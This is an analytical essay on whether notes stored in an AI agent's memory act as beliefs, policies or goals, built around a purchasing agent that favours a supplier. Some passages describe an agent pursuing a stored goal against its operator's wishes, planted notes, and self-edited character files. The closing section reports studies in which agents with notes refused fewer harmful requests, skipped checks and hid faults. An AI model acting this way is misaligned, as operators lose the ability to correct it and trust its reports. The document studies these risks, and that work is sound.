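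Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, answer Lewis's argument differently. The argument requires A° to remain the same claim while the agent's credences change. On some theories of ethics, A° does not remain the same, because "A is good" means roughly "I approve of A", so what it asserts depends on the speaker's attitudes. Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy, since A° would no longer be the claim that A is objectively good. Hájek and Pettit respond that many philosophers hold such theories for independent reasons.

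Their reply does little to show that a note can contain a desire. If "orders for B are good" only records that the agent approved of them in week one, an agent in week two can believe the record without sharing the approval. Price's proposal would matter more, because under it a note that made the agent more confident that an order for B would be good, given that B got it, would to that extent make the agent want the order.

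Others have questioned step 2. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the original equation can still hold if the agent treats facts and values as independent and learns only facts. The news in the table, however, connects a fact about the order with a claim about its goodness. They argue that after such news, it is unsurprising that learning A changes how desirable A seems. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, go further and reject step 2 as false.

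Lewis's argument therefore gives only weak support to the view about lessons. It counts against one exact equation, and philosophers have found several ways around it. It also concerns ideally rational agents that update their credences by the rules of probability, which a language model may not do. Even if the equation held, the dispute might remain. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept that a rational person's desires match the expected goodness of things. They could still disagree about whether her belief that something is good motivates her by itself.

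### When the judge reads the notes

The argument from a fixed evaluator is also less secure than it appears from the formulas. Reflexion's Evaluator was sometimes a language model too, and in programming tasks the agent wrote its own tests. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself. If a developer also gives the Evaluator access to the stored lessons, the first formula becomes r = M_e(τ, mem), and the same trajectory can get different scores depending on the memory's contents.

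In the purchasing example, suppose the model that judges each week's work also reads the note "Order parts from supplier B". One week the agent orders from A, and the parts arrive the next day. The judge marks the week as a failure because the agent ignored the note. The agent then stores "Never order from supplier A", which makes the judge even less likely to approve an order from A, however fast the delivery. The lessons started as advice on getting parts quickly and have become part of the standard the judge applies.

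A stored lesson can reach the judge even if the judge has no access to memory. Reflexion's agents in the household simulator write out their reasoning between actions, so a trajectory can repeat a stored lesson. A judge that relies on this reasoning may accept the lesson too.

The defender can answer that the judge still applies the same standard, whether the agent did its job well, and has only picked up a false belief about what that involves. This is plausible if delivery records would change the judge's verdicts. If the judge would keep failing orders from A whatever the records showed, it makes little sense to say that its standard is still speed. The first part of the case therefore holds where success is checked against something the agent can't alter, such as a known correct answer or the operator's delivery figures. But where the model judges itself with its notes in view, the lessons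 can help determine what counts as success.

### A means that has lost its reason

Even with a fixed and independent judge, the agent may keep pursuing an instrumental goal after the reason for it no longer applies. This is easy to avoid within a single episode. The purchasing agent plans to order from B because it wants parts quickly and believes B is fastest. If it learns that B's warehouse has closed, it can order elsewhere because the purpose of the order is still in its context. But the note "Order parts from supplier B" contains the conclusion but not the purpose, so when B later slows down, nothing in the note indicates that the delay matters.

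People also keep following written instructions after the reason for them has gone. A father who writes "buy goat's milk" on the kitchen board because of his daughter's allergy may still be buying it a year after the allergy ends.

Humeans disagree about how a desire for an end leads someone to take the means. On one view, the desire and the belief that the means will achieve the end move her directly, so she loses her motivation to take the means once she gives up the belief. On another, the desire and belief first produce a separate desire for the means, which then moves her. That separate desire could outlast the belief, and a stored directive might help it do so.

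Intentions make this more likely. Holton mentions them as a possible counterexample to the Humean theory, because they seem to move people but, unlike desires, are under a person's control. Someone can decide to go to the dentist on Tuesday but can't decide to want to. Once she has decided, she normally goes without reviewing her reasons, which saves effort but means she may not notice if they no longer apply. The Reflexion note that began "In the next trial, I will go to desk 1" has the form of an intention, and a later reader could likewise carry it out without reviewing the reasons for it.

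The defender's best answer is that the agent follows the note because it presumes the note is good advice. If the operator points out that B is now slower and the agent switches to A, it wanted quick parts all along and the note only gave it an outdated belief. Likewise, the father would stop buying goat's milk if someone reminded him that the allergy had gone. But this answer doesn't cover an agent that knows why it wrote the note, knows that B is now slower and orders from B anyway. That agent may have acquired a goal, or it may be acting from routine, like the man with the radios. Either way, it isn't using the note as advice about how to get parts quickly.

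Including the reason in the note would prevent many of these cases. "Order from B as long as it delivers faster than A; last week B took two days" states why B was chosen and gives the reader a condition to check. Li and colleagues' advice that skill writers state when a method applies would have the same effect. But these additions make notes longer, and memory systems often condense old notes to save space. A summary that kept the directive and cut the explanation would reduce the note to "Order parts from supplier B" again.

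## The view that stored text can itself be one of the agent's goals

The rival view is that a note can itself be one of an agent's goals, because the agent's conduct depends on both its weights and its context. The same model can buy parts for a manufacturer and answer letters for an insurer, and the two agents pursue different things because they are given different text. Suppose the software loads the sentence "Keep supplier B's share of our orders growing" from the purchasing agent's memory file into every episode. The agent orders parts from B. When a manager asks for a comparison of suppliers, it puts B first, and when it drafts next year's contract, it adds a clause that makes leaving B expensive. If it learns that B's share has fallen, it leaves the sentence unchanged and looks for more things to buy from B.

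When the stored sentence is in its context, the agent has dispositions to act that a copy without the sentence lacks. In a person, such dispositions would look like a desire, and even Smith, a Humean, treats desires as dispositions to act. By his definition, the sentence seems to have given the agent a desire.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents can have beliefs and desires under a wide range of philosophical theories. Some of these theories define a desire by its role in everyday explanations of behaviour, and developers design the text in these agents to play that role. Psychofunctionalists, who take that role from scientific psychology instead, may disagree, because the agents' inner workings differ so much from people's.

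At most, this shows that the agent has a desire while it is reading the note. Showing that the stored text is itself part of the agent's mind requires a further argument, and the best-known one is about a man with a notebook.

### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that things outside a person's head can be parts of her mind. They begin with the video game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit a gap. Turning a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 with a button, and players also use the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned the shapes, people would presumably count this as thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the head.

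Clark and Chalmers then turn from processes to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, because the information was in her memory, ready for use. They say Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her.

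An opponent could say that Otto only believes that the notebook contains the address. Clark and Chalmers answer that this adds a needless step to the explanation of almost everything he does, like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a Twin Otto, physically identical to Otto, whose notebook mistakenly gives the address as 51st Street. He walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs even though their heads are the same inside. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls the extension to particular beliefs the more contentious part of the argument.

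### The conditions applied to a memory file

Only some written records count. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, he automatically endorses that information when he reads it, and he wrote it down because he had consciously endorsed it before. They think it is arguable whether past endorsement is necessary.

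A short file that the software loads into every episode is available more consistently than Otto's notebook, which he can't take into the shower. A large memory store is less consistently available, because a directive about supplier B has no influence on an episode in which the system fails to retrieve it. The agent may also ignore text that is available, like the agents in SkillsBench that never opened the skills they had written. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats a model with an indexed file system as a single extended cognitive system, but only if the model consults the index.

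*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes that, to count as easily accessible, a memory should take little time to read or write compared with a step of reasoning. A store inside the agent's process responds in about 100 microseconds. One on a network takes about 110 milliseconds, and the paper counts using it as consulting an external tool. Clark and Chalmers were more lenient about speed. They describe a woman called Lucy, whose memory is poorly linked to the rest of her brain, and still credit her with beliefs. Access is hardly an issue for a note that is already in the agent's context.

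Automatic endorsement is harder to establish. Otto doesn't wonder whether his notebook is right, but an agent might treat the sentence about B as evidence, asking who wrote it or whether the reason for it still applies.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that endorsement can depend on where the software puts a text. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, had a persona called Paul. Its system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation, described the persona. When the software supplied this description on every turn, none of 20 sessions went wrong. When it supplied the description only at the start and then sent automated check-in messages, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong. In many of these, the agent treated Paul as somebody else, although the earlier conversation was still in its context. But if a person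 had talked with the agent at length as Paul before the description disappeared, the agent disowned the persona in none of 20 sessions. The experiment concerned an identity in one model, so it is only indirect evidence about goals, but it suggests that a memory file can't meet the endorsement condition by its contents alone.

An agent that wrote a note as its conclusion from an episode has in some sense endorsed it, whether or not any of the process was conscious. A note planted by an intruder would lack this past endorsement. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto believes what someone else has slipped into his notebook, but give no general answer. If only the other three features matter, a planted directive could become the agent's goal as easily as one it wrote itself.

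### From beliefs to desires

In Clark and Chalmers's example, Otto's notebook contains the museum's address, but his desire to see the exhibition is in his head. They mention desires outside the head only in an aside about a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals.

Their reasoning seems to extend to desires. If information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, something should count as a desire for the same reason. Suppose Otto writes "See every exhibition at the museum" in his notebook, forgets it, and goes to an exhibition whenever he reads the entry. Inga has the same wish in her memory, even when she is asleep. If Otto's notebook plays the same role as Inga's memory, he also has the wish between readings.

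However, Otto only has to accept a written address as true to use it, whereas a written wish has to motivate him. He could accept that he once wanted to see every exhibition and still not want to go today. If he does go, he may be acting on a general wish, kept in his head, to do whatever he has written down.

Clark and Chalmers could again call this step unnecessary, but that would be true only if it made no difference to what we should expect the agent to do. If the purchasing agent promotes B because it wants to serve the operator, it should stop when the operator objects, whereas if it wants business for B, it has a reason to continue. The simplicity argument therefore works less well for the agent's desires than for Otto's beliefs.

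The same difficulty arises in a version of Twin Otto. Two purchasing agents might have the same weights and instructions, but one has a note favouring A and the other a note favouring B. The notes must be the reason the agents act differently, but the notes might give them either different goals or different beliefs about what the operator wants.

### Commitments that are not desires

The note might also work as an intention, in the sense Michael Bratman described in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that intentions are distinct from both beliefs and desires. A person weighs a desire against her other desires, but once she forms an intention, she has settled what to do. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday stops weighing whether to go, starts working out how to reach the airport and turns down a dinner at home that evening. She can still change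 her mind, but she doesn't normally reconsider unless something prompts her to. Bratman thought people need such commitments because they have limited time to deliberate and have to coordinate what they do now with what they will do later.

Bratman called general intentions "policies." A driver with a policy of fastening her seat belt doesn't decide again on every trip whether to fasten it, though she might make an exception in an emergency without giving up the policy.

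"Order parts from supplier B" could be a policy in this sense. An agent with this policy would order from B when it needed parts and otherwise do nothing for B, whereas an agent that wanted business for B would look for extra things to buy. The agent with the policy might also keep ordering after B slowed down, because nothing had prompted it to reconsider.

This doesn't make the orders sensible. Bratman denied that deciding to do something creates a new reason to do it, since otherwise people could make a foolish plan reasonable just by adopting it. Similarly, storing the note doesn't make B a better supplier. The note leaves out why the agent chose B, so whether the agent reconsiders that choice depends on its training and on whether the developer has arranged for it to review old notes.

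If notes can be policies, they can contain more than know-how and beliefs about means, because a policy settles a question that the agent would otherwise have to decide. A policy is still less than a final goal, since an agent can follow it without caring how much business goes to B.

### Self-descriptions that work as constitutions

Some agents also store descriptions of themselves, often in a character file that the software loads into every interaction. Tallam (2026) argues in *Layered Mutability* that such a file functions as a constitution. An agent that reads "I am decisive" before every task may become decisive at once, whereas a person who writes it in her diary may dither for years. Although the sentence has the form of a report, it becomes true because the agent reads it, so it works more like a shopper's list, which guides what he buys, than a detective's record of the purchases.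 If the agent can edit the file, it can choose how it will act in future, and the operator may end up running a different agent from the one she approved.

Tallam tested the effect with GPT-4.1 mini on five tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment. One self-description emphasised careful reasoning that acknowledged uncertainty, and the other emphasised concise, decisive answers with few caveats. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers. Replacing the careful description with the decisive one raised the score for the decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0 and lowered the score for thoroughness from 7.0 to 4.4. With either description active, the answers scored 7.0 for how well they matched it.

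Changing the text clearly changed the agent's conduct, at least on these tasks. But a user's request to be brief would also change the answers immediately, and nobody would conclude that the model had acquired a goal of its own. The descriptions also gave the agent different ways to decide, not different outcomes to pursue. Tallam acknowledges that training often outweighs such text, which is why a simple instruction doesn't usually override deeply trained safety behaviour. Tallam also found that once the agent had stored memories, restoring the original description didn't fully restore its behaviour. So if the file is a constitution, the agent's training and memories limit its effect.

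### Whose goal it would be

If a note is a goal, something must have that goal. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers discusses what people are addressing when they talk to a language model. He speaks of quasi-desires to avoid deciding whether it has a real mind. A system has a quasi-desire if an observer can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of something with the desire. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin review Chalmers's candidates for the thing that has these states and add two of their own.

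The model is a poor candidate because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and many firms that have never dealt with supplier B may use the same model. The hardware is not a much better candidate, because successive replies in one conversation can come from servers in different places, and each server handles many conversations at once.

A more promising candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation on whatever hardware. Beckmann and Butlin cite a proposal by Goldstein and Lederman that instances want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that goals in the prompt also shape their behaviour. A stored note loaded into the prompt could supply such a goal. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some evidence for attributing states to instances, though it studied beliefs rather than goals.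 Smolin and Wilder had a model reason about a case, started separate continuations from the same point and inferred its beliefs from its answers. The beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so an instance's beliefs can differ from those of the model in general.

Chalmers favours threads, which are series of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the last. A thread can survive a change of model. But the purchasing agent starts a new conversation each week, with only its instructions and notes in context. Unless loading a note counts as continuing the old conversation, last week's instance and its thread no longer exist, so neither can still want business for B. This week's instance gets that goal from reading the notes.

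The goal may belong to a persona. Anthropic describes the AI assistant as one of many characters that a model can simulate. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a mind might be the part of an instance in which one persona is active, or the set of mechanisms in a model that produce a persona wherever it appears. On the second view, the same assistant would return every week, but it would also be working for other firms that had no note about B, so its desires would seem to conflict between conversations.

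Fraile Navarro found that some agents that had lost the description of Paul later seemed to resume normal conversation. When asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 agents that had kept the description. An agent may know from a note that Paul has a goal without treating that goal as its own.

The combination of model, software and memory store lasts from week to week. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) includes a "scaffolded" system of this sort among six possible ways to draw the boundary of an AI self. Drawing the boundary this way fits Clark and Chalmers's conclusion that Otto is an extended system that includes his notebook. If the goal belongs to the whole system, deleting the sentence about B removes at least part of what makes it that system's goal, and does not change other agents running on the same weights.

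### Causes and parts

The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse a cause of thinking with a part of it. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room warms up, but the bending takes place in the strip, not in the room. Similarly, a note may cause the agent to have a goal without being that goal.

Clark and Chalmers rely on more than causal connection. The agent uses the note constantly and without question, whereas it uses this week's delivery figures only once, though they influence it too. A defender can add that the agent depends on text more than Otto does. Otto still wants things without his notebook, but a model with an empty context has its trained tendencies and no parts to buy or operator to serve. That makes it odd to treat the weights as the agent and everything else as its surroundings.

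The objection still has force, because a model acts on its internal processing of a text. Beckmann and Butlin tested this on a small scale with Qwen 3 32B, an open model. They gave it a conversation in which the assistant had come to describe itself as conscious, then altered the model's stored internal record of the assistant's words without changing the words themselves. Asked ten times who it was, the original model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". The result is preliminary, but it shows that the same text can lead to different behaviour if the internal state differs.

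Defenders of stored goals may therefore have to say that the note gives each new instance a goal, and that this goal is an internal state that ends with the episode. This is weaker than claiming that the text is itself a goal, but it still contradicts the view that lessons do not affect goals.

Adams and Aizawa also argue that words in a notebook have meaning only by convention, while thoughts have meaning of their own. This objection is weaker against the agent's notes in particular, because if a language model's internal states also lack meaning of their own, it applies equally to goals that come from the model's training or instructions.

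### An agent that only wants to comply

Perhaps the agent promotes B only because training teaches models to follow instructions, and a directive in the context looks like an instruction. B's success would then be an instrumental goal, and the final goal would be to do what the operator wants.

This explanation is most plausible when the note has no author and appears beside the operator's instructions. It is less plausible when the software marks the file as the agent's own and the agent treats it as Anscombe's shopper would treat a list he had written himself.

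The defender can also question whether the agent's supposed wish to comply explains anything. If the agent promotes B whatever it learns about the operator's wishes, calling this compliance explains no more than saying that the man with the radios must want them on. But if the agent stops promoting B when the operator says she does not care about B's share of the orders, compliance is the better explanation, even if the agent had consulted the note constantly until then.

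## The view that neither wording nor behaviour settles which kind a lesson is

Defenders of the first two views disagree about whether the sentence on supplier B gives the purchasing agent a goal, but both sides assume that evidence could settle this. Sceptics doubt it. They argue that the obvious evidence, the note's wording and the agent's behaviour after reading it, leaves the question open.

### What a note's grammar leaves open

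Suppose a coding agent stores the note "Always run the linter first", where a linter is a program that checks code for likely mistakes without running it. The note is worded as an order, but it may only summarise three episodes in which the agent ran the linter early and finished sooner. A later reader could treat it as that kind of summary and skip the linter when correcting a spelling mistake in a manual.

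Another agent, which books travel, stores the lesson "The user dislikes delays". In later episodes it stops asking the user to confirm bookings, because waiting for an answer takes time. The lesson is worded as a statement, but it affects the agent's actions as an order to skip confirmation would, although nobody gave that order.

The same words can serve different purposes, as they do in the shopper's list and the detective's. A note can also be reworded and still serve the same purpose. A developer could rewrite the coding agent's note as "Tasks finish sooner when the linter runs first", and an agent that is trying to finish quickly might respond to both versions in the same way. Sorting notes by grammar would still put the two versions in different classes.

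The developer could instead divide the memory file into "Facts" and "Goals". This helps only if the model treats the two parts differently. It might pursue something listed under "Facts", or read an entry under "Goals" as a record of what an earlier agent was trying to achieve. Adding a sentence to explain the headings would lead to Ryle's regress, because the model would have to interpret that sentence too.

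Wording is still useful evidence of how an agent uses a note. Models learn from human writing, in which sentences phrased as orders usually work as orders, and a note that includes a reason is probably more likely to work as advice. The sceptic can accept this, because the sceptic claims only that wording doesn't guarantee a use. An observer has to look at what the agent does to find out how it uses the note.

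### Three explanations of one order

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what someone wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't determine what a person wants if the observer doesn't know how rational she is. They wrote about machines that observe people, but the mathematics applies to other agents too.

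Their argument uses three terms. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, with higher numbers for what the agent wants more. A policy π specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the agent's good reasoning and all of its biases. The three fit together when

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and wants to find p and R, but different pairs of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to ten.

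Suppose the purchasing agent can only order from A or order from B, and it orders from B. At least three pairs of planner and reward function explain this.

| Planner | Reward for ordering from A | Reward for ordering from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 0 | 1 | B |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | 0 | −1 | B |
| Fixed rule: orders from B whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | B |

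Under the first explanation, the agent wants B to get the order and acts accordingly. Under the second, it wants B not to get the order but reliably does the opposite of what it wants. Under the third, it wants nothing and follows a routine.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't remove the problem. If B slows down in March and the agent switches to A, the first explanation still fits if A has the higher reward from March, and the second still fits if A has the lower one. The third fits with a longer rule, such as "order from whichever supplier is faster". The same adjustments work for any policy, however complicated.

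Armstrong and Mindermann prove the more general result that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because the planner can return the observed policy and ignore the reward. The purchasing agent's orders are therefore compatible even with a strong preference for green paint, provided its planner ignores that preference.

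Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless. For example, doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change how the agent ranks actions. The uncertainty in the theorem is more serious because it includes reward functions that rank actions in opposite orders. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine doesn't know the reward function of the person it is trying to serve, it can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

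The theorem also bears on the dispute between the first two views. Armstrong and Mindermann mention false beliefs among the limits on human planning, so a mistaken belief can be part of the planner. If the agent keeps ordering from B after B slows down, its orders fit both an agent that wants parts quickly but has an outdated belief about B and an agent that wants B to get the business and plans perfectly well.

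### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that explain the agent's policy. A short extra instruction, "apply this planner to this reward function", turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. The policy is therefore hardly more complex than the pair.
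2. Another short instruction turns the policy into each of the explanations in the table. For the fixed rule, the instruction is "follow this policy whatever the reward". For the rational planner, it is "give 1 to the action this policy takes and 0 to every other action, then take the action with the highest reward". The anti-rational version only adds minus signs.
3. All three explanations are therefore about as simple as the simplest possible one.
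4. Any other explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple, because reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more symbols.

Even if the agent really wants fast deliveries and plans sensibly, that explanation is no simpler than the one in which it wants slow deliveries and always acts against its own goals.

A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which their favourite explanation takes a single symbol. The result therefore assumes a reasonable language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that measures that count a program's running time don't solve the problem.

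They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. Their example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence how much people will pay. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how strongly such a number sways her and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This conjecture is less secure than the theorem because they support it with qualitative arguments rather than a proof.

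### Stating the assumptions

People nevertheless often agree about what others want. If a dinner guest reaches for the salt and knocks over a glass of wine, people assume that she wanted the salt and spilled the wine by accident. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. They call them normative assumptions.

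Engineers who train models on human judgements also need such assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists the difficulty of identifying rewards as a drawback of learning from demonstrations, which it contrasts with interactive feedback. But anyone who infers a person's reward function from her feedback still has to assume some model of her preferences, whether or not they state it, as Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2026). They studied whether researchers could influence people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the assumed model.

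Stating an assumption explicitly lets others criticise it. The operator of the purchasing agent might assume that the agent generally does what furthers its goals, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. She might also assume that a model with the same weights will use a note in much the same way each week. Few people would object to either assumption. But if she assumes that an agent never acquires a goal that is missing from its instructions, she has already assumed that lessons don't change goals, so the agent's behaviour no longer counts as evidence for that view.

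### Goals as the best prediction

Some philosophers, called interpretationists, include an assumption of rationality in their definition of having a goal. Smolin and Wilder quote one such definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025). Under this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

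Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Bibliotechnism, the Novel Reference Problem, and the Attitudes of LLMs*, emphasise that very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires according to interpretationism. The paper does not claim that language models are conscious or intelligent. David Lewis held a related view about people. *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) explains that, on his view, beliefs and desires have to be whatever makes our everyday understanding of minds true, or nearly true, and that this understanding presumes that people act more or less rationally.

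Interpretationism rules out the anti-rational explanation, because an agent that always defeats its own desires is not rational. It deals less well with the fixed rule. If "the agent wants B to get the order" predicts the agent's actions well enough, then by definition the agent wants this, even if "the agent always orders from B" predicts them equally well. A routine would then count as a goal whenever the two lead to the same actions. Someone who thinks that the man who switches on every radio doesn't really want them on will object that this definition attributes too many desires.

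Another problem is that two rational explanations can work equally well. For the first few weeks, while B is faster, "it wants parts quickly and believes B is fastest" and "it wants business for B" predict the same orders. Read literally, the definition implies that the agent has both sets of beliefs and desires, since each predicts well enough. A buyer can want both things, but it seems wrong to credit an agent with a desire merely because nobody has yet seen a case in which that desire would change what it orders.

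An interpretationist could instead require the best prediction. If two explanations tied for best, there would be no fact about which of the two goals the agent had. But if the definition also covers what the agent would do in other circumstances, explanations that tie over the first few weeks may not tie overall. These two make different predictions for a week in which B is slow, even if that week never comes.

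### Changing the agent instead of watching it

The argument about simplicity also applies to physics. A physicist could replace the law of gravity and the planets' starting positions with a single law that the planets follow their actual paths wherever they start. A program for this law would be only slightly longer than one for the real theory, because it could use the real theory to calculate the paths from the actual starting positions and ignore any others it was given. This doesn't lead anyone to doubt gravity, because scientists can launch objects from different places and see that the starting place affects the path.

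A developer can experiment on an agent in a similar way. She can keep the weights and instructions fixed and replace the note about B with one about A. If the agent then orders from A, she can conclude that it does not follow the rule "order from B whatever happens". She could not have concluded this from its past orders alone.

A sceptic can correctly reply that the theorem also covers the results of this experiment, because the note is part of the situation the agent faces and a complete policy already specifies what the agent would do with any note. The agent may be following the rule "order from whichever supplier the note names". The operator has still learned that the order depends on the note. If she also assumes that the agent reads both notes in the same way, which is plausible when the weights are the same, she can work out what the note contributes.

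Looking inside the agent goes beyond its policy. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player called Alice, who must match her opponent Bob's bet or fold. Only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice matches the bet. Either of two goals could explain this, though they are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose.

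Suppose Alice is a computer program. In one version, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and matches the bet if the chance is above one half. In the other, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and matches the bet if the chance is below one half. An observer who could read the code could tell which version it was. Armstrong and Mindermann caution that this works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the same caution applies to headings in a memory file.

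A language model's weights have no such names, so researchers have to work out what its internal states represent. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The agent moved around a small grid drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It could make a bad move because it was wrong about its position, preferred the wrong square, or failed to act on what it believed and preferred.

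Okcu and colleagues trained probes, simple programs that read information off a model's internal activity, to estimate the agent's beliefs. They used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate its preferences from its moves. The agent's internal states often contained the information it needed even when it moved badly. In three failures they examined, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but walked into it anyway.

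Their estimate of the agent's preferences was rough. It correctly predicted 45.2% of the moves in new cases from the model's internal states after it had reasoned, and 29.2% from its states before. Guessing among the four possible moves would get about 25% right. When they gave the agent reasoning from a different decision, its move tended to follow that reasoning, but editing its internal states directly gave them little control over its moves. They acknowledge that their measurements don't by themselves identify the cause of each failure. A model's internal states therefore provide evidence that its behaviour doesn't, but interpreting that evidence still takes work and assumptions.

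### Judging explanations by new cases

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything the agent would do, so she has nothing left to predict. Real observers have only a limited record of an agent's behaviour, and explanations that fit that record equally well can lead to different predictions about the next case.

Some of the odd explanations are useless for prediction. One of them assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the agent does, so the operator can't apply it to a new week until she knows what the agent does that week. With the explanation that the agent wants parts quickly, she can make a prediction as soon as she has the delivery times. If her predictions are correct in many varied weeks, she has good reason to rely on that explanation, even though she could have made up others afterwards. Smolin and Wilder use this kind of test for beliefs attributed to language models,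 with choices, wordings and subjects that they did not use to fit their statistical model.

Some explanations of an agent's behaviour can't be told apart by their predictions. An agent that wants slow deliveries and always acts against its own wishes would make the same choices in any possible week as one that wants fast deliveries and acts on its wishes, so only an assumption about rationality separates the two explanations. But the explanations that worry operators, such as an outdated belief about speed and a wish to give B business, do lead to different predictions about what the agent will do when it sees new delivery figures.

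### Undecided or undecidable

A sceptic may claim only that the evidence now available doesn't show whether a note supplies a means, a belief or a goal. This is probably true of most notes in use. Operators typically have the stored sentence and a record of what the agent did in fairly similar circumstances, and several explanations fit both, so they need better evidence to decide between them.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that an observer can't work out an agent's goals from its policy without further assumptions. This leaves open whether the agent has definite goals, so the theorem doesn't establish the stronger claim that there is no fact about whether a lesson is know-how or a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann refer to a "true decomposition" that simplicity fails to pick out, and the two versions of Alice want different things although they make the same move.

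The sceptic's strong claim also requires the premise that having a goal is nothing more than what an observer can usefully say about behaviour. Daniel Dennett came close to this in *Intentional Systems* (1971), arguing that a thing counts as having beliefs and desires only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of what he saw as an emerging consensus. On that view, beliefs and desires do not strictly speaking exist, although people can hardly do without talking about them.

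Other philosophers reject the premise, because they think two agents could behave identically in all circumstances and still have different goals. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a prominent approach of this kind, which looks inside a language model for representations that could constitute its beliefs, desires and intentions. A difference in goals would then have to show up in the agents' internal mechanisms, and Chalmers's *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses the research that explains AI systems by such mechanisms.

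Interpretationists don't have to accept the strong claim either. They can hold that an agent really has a goal if the explanation that attributes it predicts the agent's actions across a wide range of circumstances better than rival explanations do. For them, the question of which goal the agent has lacks an answer only when the best explanations predict equally well in every possible case. Such a tie doesn't matter to an operator who cares only about getting her parts, because she would expect the same orders under either explanation. It would matter to someone who wanted to give the agent what it wants, if the tied explanations attributed opposite desires to it.

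The strong claim may also be true of some notes and false of others. Suppose an agent that has read the note about B favours B in its orders, ignores B when it drafts contracts, and drops B altogether if a request contains the word "urgent". No belief, goal or simple routine concerning B would predict this behaviour well, so there might be no fact about whether the note had given the agent a goal. Another agent with the same note might promote B so consistently that hardly anyone would doubt it had one.

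## Whether practical lessons change what agents are willing to do

Most notes that agents store concern ordinary work, such as how to fill in a form or whether a user wants to be asked before the agent deletes a file. In 2026, several research groups tested whether such notes also affect how agents act on tasks that call for caution. In many of the tests, agents with notes refused fewer harmful requests, skipped more checks and hid more faults than the same models without notes.

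Being willing to do something isn't the same as wanting it, so a change in what an agent is willing to do doesn't necessarily show that a lesson has changed its goals. A taxi driver who hears that the roads are safe may become willing to drive at night without wanting to. Similarly, an agent may drop a precaution because it has a new goal, but it may also do so because it believes that the user doesn't want the precaution, or because a familiar situation triggers a familiar action.

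### Notes from harmless tasks

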